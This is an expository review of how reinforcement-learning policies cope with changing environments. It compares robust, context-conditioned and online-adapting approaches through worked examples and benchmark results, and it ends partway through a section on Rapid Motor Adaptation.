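# Reinforcement learning policies in changing environments: context-conditioned and adaptive approaches compared

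## What counts as a changing environment, and how can a policy cope with one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to train walking robots, traffic-signal controllers, recommender systems and game players. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, today usually a neural network, that maps the agent's situation to an action. Most training methods assume that the environment's rules will stay the same, but real environments often change. Friction drops, a motor weakens or the goal moves, and a policy that did well in training can then fail. Researchers have tried three remedies: a fixed policy that tolerates variation, a policy that infers the current conditions and acts on them, and a policy that keeps learning after deployment.

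### The Markov decision process, and a robot on ice

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma \rangle$. Take a four-legged robot. Its state $s \in S$ holds its joint angles, tilt and velocity. Its action $a \in A$ is a set of motor torques. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the robot ends up in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number, say forward speed minus a penalty for falling. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to maximise the expected return,

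$$G_t = \sum_{i > t} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the reward received at step $i$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Training usually runs in episodes, stretches of interaction that end when the robot falls or time runs out, after which the environment resets. "Markov" means that the current state and action hold everything that helps to predict the next state.

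Now the robot walks off concrete onto ice. Its joint angles and velocity may be the same as a moment ago, and the policy sends the same torques, but the foot slides. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ has changed while $s$ and $a$ have not. The best action has probably changed too, because the long push-off that gave the fastest gait on concrete now makes the robot fall.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) lists two conditions behind the standard convergence proofs: rewards stay within bounds, and the transition and reward functions do not vary over time. A changing environment violates the second. The algorithms are forms of stochastic approximation, so they roughly average many noisy samples, and an average is only useful if the samples come from one source. If a certain push-off keeps a robot upright 95 times in 100 on concrete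 and 35 times in 100 on ice, a learner that pools equal amounts of experience from the two surfaces estimates 65 in 100, which is wrong on both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) argues that methods that store and replay old experience are especially vulnerable to this problem. Methods that learn only from fresh data avoid outdated samples, but they may not gather enough data before the next change.

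An environment can contain movement without being a changing one in this sense. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene differs at every step, but the environment has not shifted because the rule is constant. Replacing that rule with random moves would be a shift. By the same reasoning, the ice counts as a change because the robot's state omits the friction under each foot. If the state included it, ice would be one more region of the state space to learn about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that writing down states and actions does not make a problem an MDP unless the state contains the information needed for prediction.

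### Contexts

The missing variables are called the context, which is whatever determines how the environment behaves, such as friction, payload or goal. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a model built around it. A contextual MDP is a tuple $(C, S, A, M(c))$, in which $C$ is the set of possible contexts and $M$ maps each context $c$ to an ordinary MDP with its own transitions, rewards and starting states. The MDPs in the family share their states and actions. The motivating example was a website whose visitors differ in age, gender and device. The visitor is the context, which is never observed directly and stays fixed until the visit ends.

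Two years earlier, *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) had proposed a similar model with more structure. In a hidden-parameter MDP, the context $c$ is a short vector of numbers that enters the transition function, $p(s' \mid s, a, c)$, and is drawn from a prior distribution at the start of each task. In the paper's example, a batter who has swung several bats needs only the length and weight of a new one to use it, without relearning how to swing. The model makes two strong assumptions, that the context stays fixed for the whole task and that the agent knows when a new task has begun. The robot on ice violates both, since friction changes mid-stride and the robot gets no signal that it has changed.

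Different contexts do not always require different behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also tested their method on cartpole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced, and varied the pole's mass and length. This changed the physics, but the best policy was still to push the cart left when the pole falls left. Such contexts are overlapping, meaning that one policy without memory can handle them all well. Non-overlapping contexts require incompatible actions in the same state.

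### A changing world as a fixed world with a hidden part

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the full state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the contextual MDP as a POMDP whose full state is the pair $(s, c)$, where $c$ stays fixed within an episode. If the agent observes both $s$ and $c$, it faces an ordinary MDP. If it observes only $s$, two moments that look identical may require different actions, and the agent can tell them apart only from the history (the recent states, actions and rewards). Kirk and colleagues therefore allow the policy to take the history as input, which lets it adapt.

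Hallak and colleagues had granted that a POMDP can represent their model, but they thought it too general because it doesn't use the fact that the context stays fixed. It also usually needs a probability distribution over contexts, which they preferred not to assume. Both descriptions fit the same problem, so the disagreement is about which is more convenient.

The redescription also covers contexts that change over time. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any MDP whose transitions and rewards vary with time is equivalent to a POMDP with fixed rules. Including time in the state, $\hat{s} = (s, t)$, turns the time-varying function $p(s' \mid s, a, t)$ into a constant one, $p(\hat{s}' \mid \hat{s}, a)$. The environment is then stationary, but the agent does not observe the time component of its state. *Forager* (2026), which describes a small testbed for continual learning, treats rewards in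 the same way. If the reward function switches every $\tau$ steps, the agent faces partial observability because the process behind the switching is hidden from it.

The redescription by itself helps very little. A robot can count its own steps, so $t$ could be an input to the policy, but no value of $t$ ever repeats, and what the robot learned at step 5,000 doesn't apply at step 5,001 unless something connects the two. Khetarpal and colleagues state that arbitrary change gives no consistent signal and makes learning impossible. The redescription starts to help when a context can replace $t$, which requires some knowledge, assumed or learned, of how the context behaves.

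Xie and colleagues assume that the context changes between episodes according to its own transition rule, $p(c^{i+1} \mid c^{i})$. An agent that knew $c$ could treat the pair $(s,c)$ as an ordinary state, so the remaining task is to infer the context and learn how it changes. Other researchers assume a known number of regimes, which are periods when the rules stay the same, and fit a hidden-state model to the switches between them. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reviews this approach. A weaker assumption limits how fast the environment can change. For any transition probability or reward $f$ and any input $x$, it requires that $|f(x,t) - f(x,t')| < \kappa\,|t - t'|$ for some constant $\kappa$. Recent experience is then nearly accurate, but the agent has no information about the direction of change.

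The agent must also be able to infer the context from the history early enough to act on it. For episodes too short for this, Hallak and colleagues suggest optimising the worst case over all possible MDPs, so that the agent acts cautiously instead of trying to infer its context.

### Four questions about a change

The term "non-stationary" covers so many situations that two successful results described that way may have little in common. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, sort the cases by what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is. (In their title, "context" means the interaction history that a model receives as input, not the hidden conditions.) The speed of change relative to an episode should be considered separately.

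**What changes?** Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into five parts that can shift separately. For example, the robot might start on a slope (starting state), its camera might fog up (observation), a cheaper chip might round the network's numbers (execution of the policy), the ground might be icy (transitions), or it might get a new destination (reward). Run and Ding add the meaning of actions. If a technician swaps two motor cables, the command for the left leg moves the right one. In MDP notation this is also a change in $p(s' \mid s, a)$, but it invalidates every stored memory that involves those legs. Most research, according to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), deals with transitions and rewards that change from one episode to the next. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues examined tested a change in the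 observation mechanism or in the execution of the policy.

**How does it unfold?** For abrupt change, Padakandla uses a sequence of change points $T_1 < T_2 < \dots$, the moments at which one regime gives way to another:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} p_0(s' \mid s,a) & t < T_1 \\ p_1(s' \mid s,a) & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \;\vdots \end{cases}$$

Drift has no clear change point, as when rubber foot pads wear smooth over months. Regimes can also recur, as rush hour does at a junction managed by a traffic-signal controller. An agent should drop old experience after a one-off jump, discount it under drift, and keep it if the old regime will return. Run and Ding argue that this complicates testing, because an agent that uses only recent data can excel under one-way drift, and one that keeps all its data can excel when regimes recur, even if neither can tell valid evidence from stale.

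The source of a change gives some hint of whether it will be sudden or gradual. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, separates contexts that the environment imposes from those that the agent causes. When a robot steps from a footpath onto grass, friction jumps suddenly and then stays constant for a long time. The robot's battery charge declines gradually as its own movements drain it.

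Environments differ in how fast the context changes relative to an episode. When the context changes only between episodes, everything the agent has seen since the last reset is evidence about the current context. When it changes within an episode, some of what the agent has seen comes from the earlier context and is now misleading. Domain randomisation, which means training in simulation with parameters such as friction drawn at random from a range, normally supplies only changes between episodes. Run and Ding therefore do not count success on held-out parameter settings as evidence of coping with change. A policy may walk well at any constant friction and still fall when the friction drops halfway across the room.

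**Can the agent see a change?** Sometimes a label or instruction announces the change. More often the agent has to notice that its actions no longer produce the usual results, which takes one step on ice but much longer when reward arrives late. A failing sensor can make the world seem to have changed when the physics is the same. Wibowo and colleagues construct the opposite case, a real change that the agent can't detect from what it first sees. The agent initially starts on the left with probability 0.7. Then that probability falls to 0.3 and, at the same time, someone mirrors the camera, so that right looks like left. The agent's first view is "left" 70% of the time both before and after the change. It can discover the change only by moving and seeing the image move the wrong way.

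In these terms the robot's ice is an abrupt change in dynamics, within an episode, unannounced but quickly felt.

### Three places where adaptation can happen

A robust policy is a fixed function $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ with weights $\theta$ and no memory or context input. It does not adapt, so training, often with domain randomisation, has to make it acceptable across the whole range of contexts. Biedenkapp gives a minimal case in which this cannot work. Context and action are each a single bit, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally likely, no policy that receives only the state can average a reward above one half.

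A context-conditioned policy takes the context, or an estimate of it, as an input alongside the state. In Biedenkapp's game, such a policy plays the opposite of $c$ and wins every time. If $c$ is hidden but fixed, it can be inferred from the first reward, so a policy with access to its history can avoid losing after the first move. The policy can process the history directly, using a recurrent network or a sequence model, or it can use a context encoder, a separate network that estimates the context from the history.

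Online updating changes the weights themselves, using the data that the agent meets in deployment. Run and Ding contrast the two kinds of adaptation in a pair of formulas. With $h_t$ for the history, the context-conditioned policy is

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t, h_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed},$$

and the online updater is

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \tau_{1:k}).$$

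Here $\tau_{1:k}$ is the $k$ stretches of experience gathered so far, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that scores the policy on them, and $\alpha$ is the step size for reducing that loss. A slip on the ice changes the input $h_t$ in the first formula, so the same function returns a different action, whereas in the second formula the slip changes the function itself.

A recurrent network counts as a context-conditioned policy because its weights stay fixed, even though its internal memory changes at every step. A hypernetwork, a network that takes the context and outputs weights for the policy, also belongs in this group if its own weights stay fixed. The agent of Xie and colleagues is a hybrid, because it conditions its policy on a predicted context and keeps training all its networks as new episodes arrive.

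The choice between fixed and updated weights affects more than reward. Kirk and colleagues point out that in high-stakes uses someone may have to verify or audit the policy, at some expense, and would probably have to repeat the work after every update. This favours fixed weights, but a fixed policy can respond only in ways that training prepared it for. For example, a history full of slips doesn't help a network that never learned what slipping implies.

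### Dynamic regret

To compare the three approaches one needs a yardstick that moves with the environment. Ordinary, or static, regret measures the reward an agent lost compared with the best single policy over the whole run. In a changing world that policy may be poor most of the time. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for each moment. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\text{D-Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_k^{\pi_k^*}(s_1^k) - V_k^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \right],$$

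where $s_1^k$ is the starting state of episode $k$, $V_k^{\pi}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the rules in force during that episode, $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent used, and $\pi_k^*$ is the best policy for those rules. In words, it is the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy for the current moment. When the rules change within episodes, the sum runs over time steps instead, the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses. Dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, as *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) notes, and the two coincide when one policy is best in every episode.

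Suppose the robot walks 50 episodes on concrete and 50 on ice and has two gaits. Striding earns 10 per episode on concrete and 0 on ice, while shuffling earns 4 on concrete and 7 on ice. A robot that always shuffles collects 550, more than the 500 it would get by always striding, so its static regret is zero. Switching gaits with the surface would have earned 850, so its dynamic regret is 300.

An agent that has to discover a hidden context should not expect zero dynamic regret. Hallak and colleagues measured their algorithm against an all-knowing agent and observed that the learner loses some reward in every new episode before it identifies the context, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Better guarantees have to assume a limit on how much the environment changes. This limit is commonly a variation budget, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement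 Learning* (2025) defines as the total change in rewards and transitions from episode to episode over the whole run.

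## When is one fixed policy enough, and when must it know the context?

A fixed policy without memory is enough when the same actions work across contexts, as they often do when only the payload varies, but not when a motor may be wired backwards. The training method determines what kind of compromise the policy makes, but not which of these cases engineers face.

### Training for the average

Domain randomisation adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average return over contexts drawn from a distribution $p(c)$. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. The objective, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) writes out for simulator settings such as friction and mass, is then

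$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[ J_c(\pi_\theta) \right].$$

Most engineers draw $c$ uniformly from a range.

In the earlier example of the robot with two gaits, striding earns 10 on concrete and 0 on ice, while shuffling earns 4 on concrete and 7 on ice. If a fraction $p$ of the training episodes take place on concrete, striding averages $10p$ and shuffling $7 - 3p$. Training therefore favours striding once $p$ exceeds 7/13, or about 54%. The policy then strides on ice as well, because its input doesn't distinguish the two surfaces.

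A single policy trained across varied contexts works well when those contexts are similar enough. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated quadrotor that learned to balance an inverted pendulum in two training runs, one with constant physical parameters and one in which the mass, inertia and motor response times each varied by up to 10% either way. On 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the policy trained with variation averaged 643 and the other averaged 440, though both scores had a wide spread. The policy trained with variation scored lower during training, 398 against 428, because it had to prepare for parameters other than the nominal ones.

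Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, found a similar trade-off on real racing drones. A single network, which computes motor commands from the current state alone, flew physically different quadcopters. Controllers trained without randomisation failed when moved from simulation to the real drone, while more randomisation made the controllers more robust but slower. This is to be expected, since a network that can't distinguish strong motors from weak ones has to take each corner at a speed the weak ones can manage.

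A training range can be too wide as well as too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 m/s after training on a moderate range, 0.27 m/s on a wide one and 0.35 m/s on a narrow one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a policy that has to cope with widely different dynamics may act cautiously even on its intended robot. A wider range also makes the learning problem harder, according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

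### Training for the worst case

An average gives little weight to rare contexts. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that this can be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires the agent to perform well even in conditions that hardly affect the average. The alternative is the robust MDP, which replaces the distribution over contexts with a set $C$ of possible ones (the uncertainty set) and maximises the return in the worst of them:

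$$\max_\pi \; \min_{c \in C} \; J_c(\pi).$$

This formula doesn't include probabilities, so a rare context counts as much as a common one. At worst, striding earns 0 and shuffling earns 4, so a robot that must commit to one gait shuffles. If only one episode in a hundred takes place on ice, the robot averages 4.03 per episode by shuffling, but would have averaged 9.90 by striding.

Many robust methods are more pessimistic still, because they apply the minimum at every step. With $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of transition functions considered possible, the value of a state becomes

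$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right].$$

The policy thus prepares for an adversary who can pick the most harmful surface at each footstep. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) notes that robust solutions tend to be overly conservative, and describes a "soft-robust" variant that replaces the minimum with an average over the set. Other compromises shrink the set to exclude implausible physics, or optimise only for the worst part of the distribution. For example, EPOpt, which the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) covers, maximises the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction of sampled contexts. According to the review, conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance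 needlessly.

Training a policy for the worst case doesn't always give it better worst-case scores than domain randomisation. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) introduced M2TD3 and tested it on simulated robots against adversarial disturbances. M2TD3 had better worst-case scores than domain randomisation in every scenario except those with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In the benchmark *RRLS* (2024), domain randomisation had better worst-case scores than RARL, which trains the policy against a learned adversary, on all but three tasks. *RRLS* suggests that some tasks don't need a conservative policy.

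Domain randomisation has a different weakness here, which is that its worst-case performance varies widely between training runs. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), its normalised worst-case score on one four-legged robot task averaged −0.43 across runs, with a spread of 0.96. Two runs that differ only in random seed can therefore produce policies that differ greatly in safety.

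### A cart whose motor may be reversed

Optimizing either objective gives one rule $\pi(a \mid s)$, and caution helps only if some action is tolerable in every context. A small example shows what happens when no such action exists.

Suppose a cart earns a reward of 1 for each step it moves right and 0 for each step it moves left. Its motor is wired either normally or in reverse, with equal probability, and the policy receives the same observation at every step. This is equivalent to the one-bit game from Biedenkapp's paper, except that the wiring may also change during the run.

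A policy with neither memory nor context amounts to a single number, the probability $q$ of commanding "right". It earns $q$ per step with normal wiring and $1-q$ with reversed wiring, so it averages

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = 0.5$$

whatever $q$ is. Domain randomisation has nothing to improve, because all policies tie. Worst-case training maximises the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which gives $q = 0.5$, so the most cautious policy available is a coin flip.

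A policy that receives the wiring as an input earns 1. A policy that remembers only its last command and the result can do almost as well. If the cart moved right, it repeats the command, and if the cart moved left, it sends the opposite one. It therefore always sends the command that would have been correct one step earlier, and fails only when the wiring has just changed. If the wiring reverses with probability $\rho$ at each step, then after the first step this policy earns

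$$1 - \rho$$

per step on average. With one reversal per hundred steps it earns 0.99. At $\rho = 0.5$ it earns 0.5, no better than the coin flip, because the last result then carries no information about the next one. A policy can thus do without an explicit context if its history reveals the context, but only when the context usually lasts longer than it takes to detect.

A policy without memory can do better than expected when the state reveals information about the context. Suppose that the wiring stays constant and the policy receives the cart's position. It could command "right" at the starting point and anywhere beyond it, and "left" anywhere behind it. With normal wiring, the cart moves right forever and earns 1 per step. With reversed wiring, it alternates between the start and the position behind it, and earns 0.5 per step. The average rises to 0.75 because the position reflects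 the effects of past commands.

### How much a conflict costs

In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) present a theorem that for any two contexts, either a single policy is optimal in both, or there is at least one conflict state, which the agent can reach in both contexts and in which the best actions differ. If a conflict state exists, no policy that receives only the state is optimal in both contexts, but one that also receives the context can be.

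The theorem concerns exact optimality, so it doesn't measure how much return an agent loses by not knowing the context. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) uses a geometric example to show how much this loss can vary. An agent starts at the centre of a plane, and the context determines which of several circles gives a reward. If the circles overlap, an agent that doesn't know the context can walk straight to their intersection and lose little. If they lie in different directions, it has to visit them one after another, and its return can be arbitrarily worse than that of an agent that knows where to go. The loss therefore depends on whether progress in one context is also progress in the others.

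### CARL: the same context input helps in one task and not in another

*Contextualize Me* also introduced CARL, a library of familiar test environments. Researchers can vary the environments' physical settings, such as gravity, friction and limb length, and either show these settings to the agent or hide them.

In the first experiment, Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the standard version of Pendulum, a simple task in which the agent must swing a rod upright and hold it there. They then tested it while multiplying one setting at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the range of starting angles and velocities made almost no difference, but changing gravity, rod length, maximum speed or the simulation's time step could ruin performance. This shows how brittle ordinary training is, but it doesn't show whether a single policy could have handled the variation, because the agent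 had practised in only one context.

A second experiment compared a general agent with specialists on cartpole, the pole-balancing task. The general agent trained on 64 pole lengths without observing the length, while a separate specialist trained on each one. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes. Pendulum showed a similar but smaller gap. Different pole lengths are usually overlapping contexts, so a single policy that handles all of them may well exist, but training on them together did not find it.

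The researchers then gave agents the context by appending it to the state. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, they varied the viscosity of the surroundings between 1 and 2.5 times the default. The agents with the extra input learned faster and more stably, reached a higher final score and failed less often in tests. On Pendulum with rods of varying length, the extra input made no meaningful difference to average performance, and the agent without it did far better at some test lengths.

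On cartpole, whether context information helped depended on which settings varied together. The agent that received it coped better with long intervals between decisions when pole length and the interval varied, but did much worse than the agent without it when pole length and gravity varied. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancel out. This is physically plausible because how fast a pole falls depends roughly on the ratio of gravity to length, and many combinations share the same ratio. The network may then have to learn to ignore two inputs whose differences hardly matter for control.

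In an earlier version of the work, *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021), showing agents the rod length did improve training on Pendulum. That experiment used a different learning algorithm, a different distribution of lengths and 5 random seeds rather than the later version's 20. The benefit of a context input thus seems to depend on the learning algorithm and the range of contexts as well as the task. In another test from 2021, agents trained to land a simulated spacecraft under gravities centred on that of Mars. Agents that received the gravity value crashed less often on Mars and the Moon, whose gravities lay inside the training range. On planets with much stronger gravity, agents crashed more often whether or not they received the value.

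CARL's tests therefore mix two questions: whether the contexts require different actions, and whether the network can use a number appended to its input. Answering the first requires contexts that clearly conflict.

### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, built such a test, the Actuator Inversion Benchmark. In its basic form the context includes a hidden sign $c \in \{+1, -1\}$ that multiplies every action before it takes effect:

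$$p(s' \mid s, a, c) = p(s' \mid s, c \cdot a).$$

The reversible motor appears again in tasks such as balancing a pole, running and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Other tasks swap two control channels, so that the command for the shoulder moves the wrist. One task varies a coefficient $c_1$ continuously instead of using a switch. Its state $x$ changes at the rate $c_1 a + c_2 a^2$, and the agent must keep $x$ near zero. When $c_1$ crosses zero, the correct direction of action flips. For comparison, five tasks vary only quantities such as mass, friction, gravity, tendon length and motor strength.

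Benad and colleagues define overlap by the loss in the worst context. Let $\bar J_c(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, rescaled by fixed bounds for each task, and let $\pi_c^*$ be the best policy for that context. A set of contexts $C$ is non-overlapping if there is some $\epsilon > 0$ such that every policy that receives only the state satisfies

$$\max_{c \in C} \left( \bar J_c(\pi_c^*) - \bar J_c(\pi) \right) \ge \epsilon.$$

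Otherwise the contexts overlap. Applied strictly, this definition would make almost any physical variation non-overlapping, because a heavier robot needs at least slightly different torques. In practice, the researchers assigned the labels by judgement, based partly on how well strong agents without context had performed. Such agents' poor results on tasks labelled non-overlapping are therefore unsurprising.

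For reversed actions there is also a proof. Let $-\pi$ be the policy that sends the opposite of every command from $\pi$. Running $\pi$ with reversed wiring is the same as running $-\pi$ with normal wiring, so if both wirings are equally likely, the average return is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left( J_{+1}(\pi) + J_{+1}(-\pi) \right).$$

If a policy and its opposite can't both make progress, this sum is small for every $\pi$, so randomised training can't raise it. For the cart, the two terms are $q$ and $1-q$, which gives 0.5 again. The proof covers only policies without memory.

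Each agent trained on 20 contexts. The researchers then tested it on those 20, on 20 new ones from the same ranges, and on 20 with physical quantities outside the training ranges, using ten episodes per context and ten random seeds. The sign or swap took the same two values in all three sets, so the new contexts had unfamiliar masses or arm lengths but no new kind of rewiring. The context stayed fixed within each episode. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. The first two columns of scores combine all three sets.

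| Agent | Source of context information | Overlapping | Non-overlapping | All tasks, outside training ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Concatenation | true context | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Decision Adapter | true context | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| AMAGO | history, through a recurrent network | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| PEARL variant | history, through a probabilistic encoder | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
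| Plain context encoder (DMA) | history | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Improved encoder (DMA\*) | history | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Shared hypernetwork (DMA\*-SH) | history | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Giving the agent the true context as an extra input raised its score from 0.41 to 0.74 when the contexts did not overlap, but did not change its score when they overlapped.

AMAGO is an agent with a recurrent network, trained by reinforcement learning over many tasks and given no context. It scored 0.73 on the non-overlapping tasks, within a point of the agent that was given the true context. As with the cart, the simplest policy lacked a way to tell the contexts apart, and memory provided one almost as well as a label did. However, AMAGO used many more parameters than the other agents, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

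PEARL infers a probability distribution over contexts, and the variant in the table trains its encoder to help predict the next state. Benad and colleagues call it uncompetitive when contexts don't overlap and attribute this to its bias toward context estimates that vary smoothly. However, its aggregate score of 0.73 equals AMAGO's, so the handicap looks modest unless PEARL is compared with the best method, which scores 0.80.

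Context input did not help on Walker when gravity and motor strength varied. On new contexts from within the training ranges, domain randomisation scored 909 out of 1,000 and concatenation with the true context scored 904. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that context input does harm. In the CARL experiments, however, context input did help the same simulated body when viscosity varied. Whether a fixed policy is enough therefore depends on what varies and over what range, as well as on the robot.

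### Adding the context or multiplying by it

The agents in the table also differ in how the context enters the network. The simplest method, concatenation, appends $c$ to the state, and the first layer computes a weighted sum of both. The context can then shift the values inside the network, but it doesn't change the weights that process the state.

A hypernetwork changes those weights. In the Decision Adapter, which Beukman and colleagues designed, the early layers of the policy turn the state into a list of features $x$. A separate network $H$ takes the context and outputs weights for a small extra module $A$, the adapter. The policy then passes

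$$\tilde{x} = x + A\big(x;\, H(c)\big)$$

to its next layer. All contexts share $H$, so experience with one payload can improve the response to another. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

This suits a reversed motor because the controller needs to learn the task only once, and the context determines whether its commands are flipped. Suppose the adapter is a single matrix $W(c)$, so that $\tilde{x} = x + W(c)\,x$. With normal wiring, the hypernetwork can output $W = 0$, which leaves $x$ unchanged. With reversed wiring, it can output $W = -2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which gives $\tilde{x} = -x$. If the final layer is linear with no constant term, every command then changes sign.

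Benad and colleagues prove that concatenation can't reproduce this multiplication exactly when the context estimate varies continuously. The usual networks use units that output either zero or their input, so they compute functions made of flat pieces. The product $c \cdot s$ is curved because its slope in $s$ changes steadily with $c$, so no finite number of flat pieces can match it everywhere.

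The proof needs some care, because a wiring sign takes only two values. If the state $s$ is a number between $-M$ and $M$, a network with concatenated input can compute

$$|s + cM| - M,$$

which equals $s$ when $c = 1$ and $-s$ when $c = -1$. For a known sign, then, concatenation is sufficient in principle. The trouble starts when the agent has to estimate the sign. Suppose the true value is 1 and the estimate is 0.9. Multiplication gives $0.9s$, a slightly weak command in the right direction. The formula above gives $s - 0.1M$ for most states, which has the wrong sign whenever $s$ lies between 0 and $0.1M$. A trained network needn't adopt this particular formula, but Benad and colleagues expect the same kind of sensitivity wherever a network has to draw a sharp boundary between two modes.

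The scores support this argument, though the effect is much smaller than that of having context at all. On the non-overlapping tasks, replacing concatenation with the Decision Adapter raised the score from 0.74 to 0.77 when the agent received the true context. With an inferred context, switching from concatenation to a shared hypernetwork raised it from 0.75 to 0.80. Hypernetworks also help when engineers don't know which variables matter. Beukman and colleagues found that irrelevant context variables harmed the Decision Adapter less than they harmed concatenation.

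The shared-hypernetwork agent outscored agents that received the context, even though it had to infer it. Its hypernetwork learns only from predicting how the state will change, and the policy and the value estimate reuse the weights it generates. Benad and colleagues found that its context estimates carried less information about the true context than those of simpler encoders. They suggested after the fact that the estimates keep the wiring sign but blur details such as exact mass, which keeps the policy from depending on details that mislead it outside the training range. Training the hypernetwork only on prediction does seem to matter, because returns fell almost to zero on the non-overlapping tasks they tried when the policy's own learning signal could also alter it. The agent trains 79% more slowly than the plain context encoder.

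The paper lists several limits. Errors in the learned dynamics model pass directly into the context estimate, which could impair adaptation when the dynamics shift rapidly. Multiplication may help less when the context alters the reward, or when it requires behaviour that isn't a transformed version of the old one. A hypernetwork that is too small can't express the necessary changes, and one that is too large can overfit. All the tests were in simulation. The wiring also never changed during an episode, so the scores don't measure how quickly any of these agents would detect a motor that reverses while the robot is moving.

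## How can a policy infer the context from its last few movements?

When a controller commands a joint to move, the actual movement differs from the command by an amount that depends on the payload, ground friction and motor strength. A context encoder can use these differences to estimate the context without changing the policy's weights. Many current designs follow Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021). The RMA walking robot adjusted to a new load or surface in under a second. It also had to handle contexts that changed while it was moving, unlike the agents in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark.

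### Rapid Motor Adaptation

RMA trains a walking controller for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. The training has two phases, both in simulation.

In the first phase the policy receives the true context, which a simulator can report. The context $c_t$ is a list of 17 numbers: three for the payload's mass and position, twelve for the strength of the individual motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain under the feet. A small network $\mu$ compresses this list into a latent $z_t$ of 8 numbers. The policy $\pi$ takes the latent together with the robot's state and its previous action:

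$$z_t = \mu(c_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the latent retains the information about the context that helps the policy choose actions. Its 8 numbers need not correspond to physical quantities. This avoids having to separate physical parameters that can affect the motion in the same way. For example, if a heavy load and weak motors both make the body sag, it may not be possible to distinguish them from the history, but the policy may not need the distinction.

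A real robot can't look up its own friction coefficient. The second phase therefore trains a context encoder $\phi$ to recover the latent from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(s_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

This is ordinary supervised learning. The simulator supplies the correct answer $z_t$, and training reduces the squared error $\lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2$.

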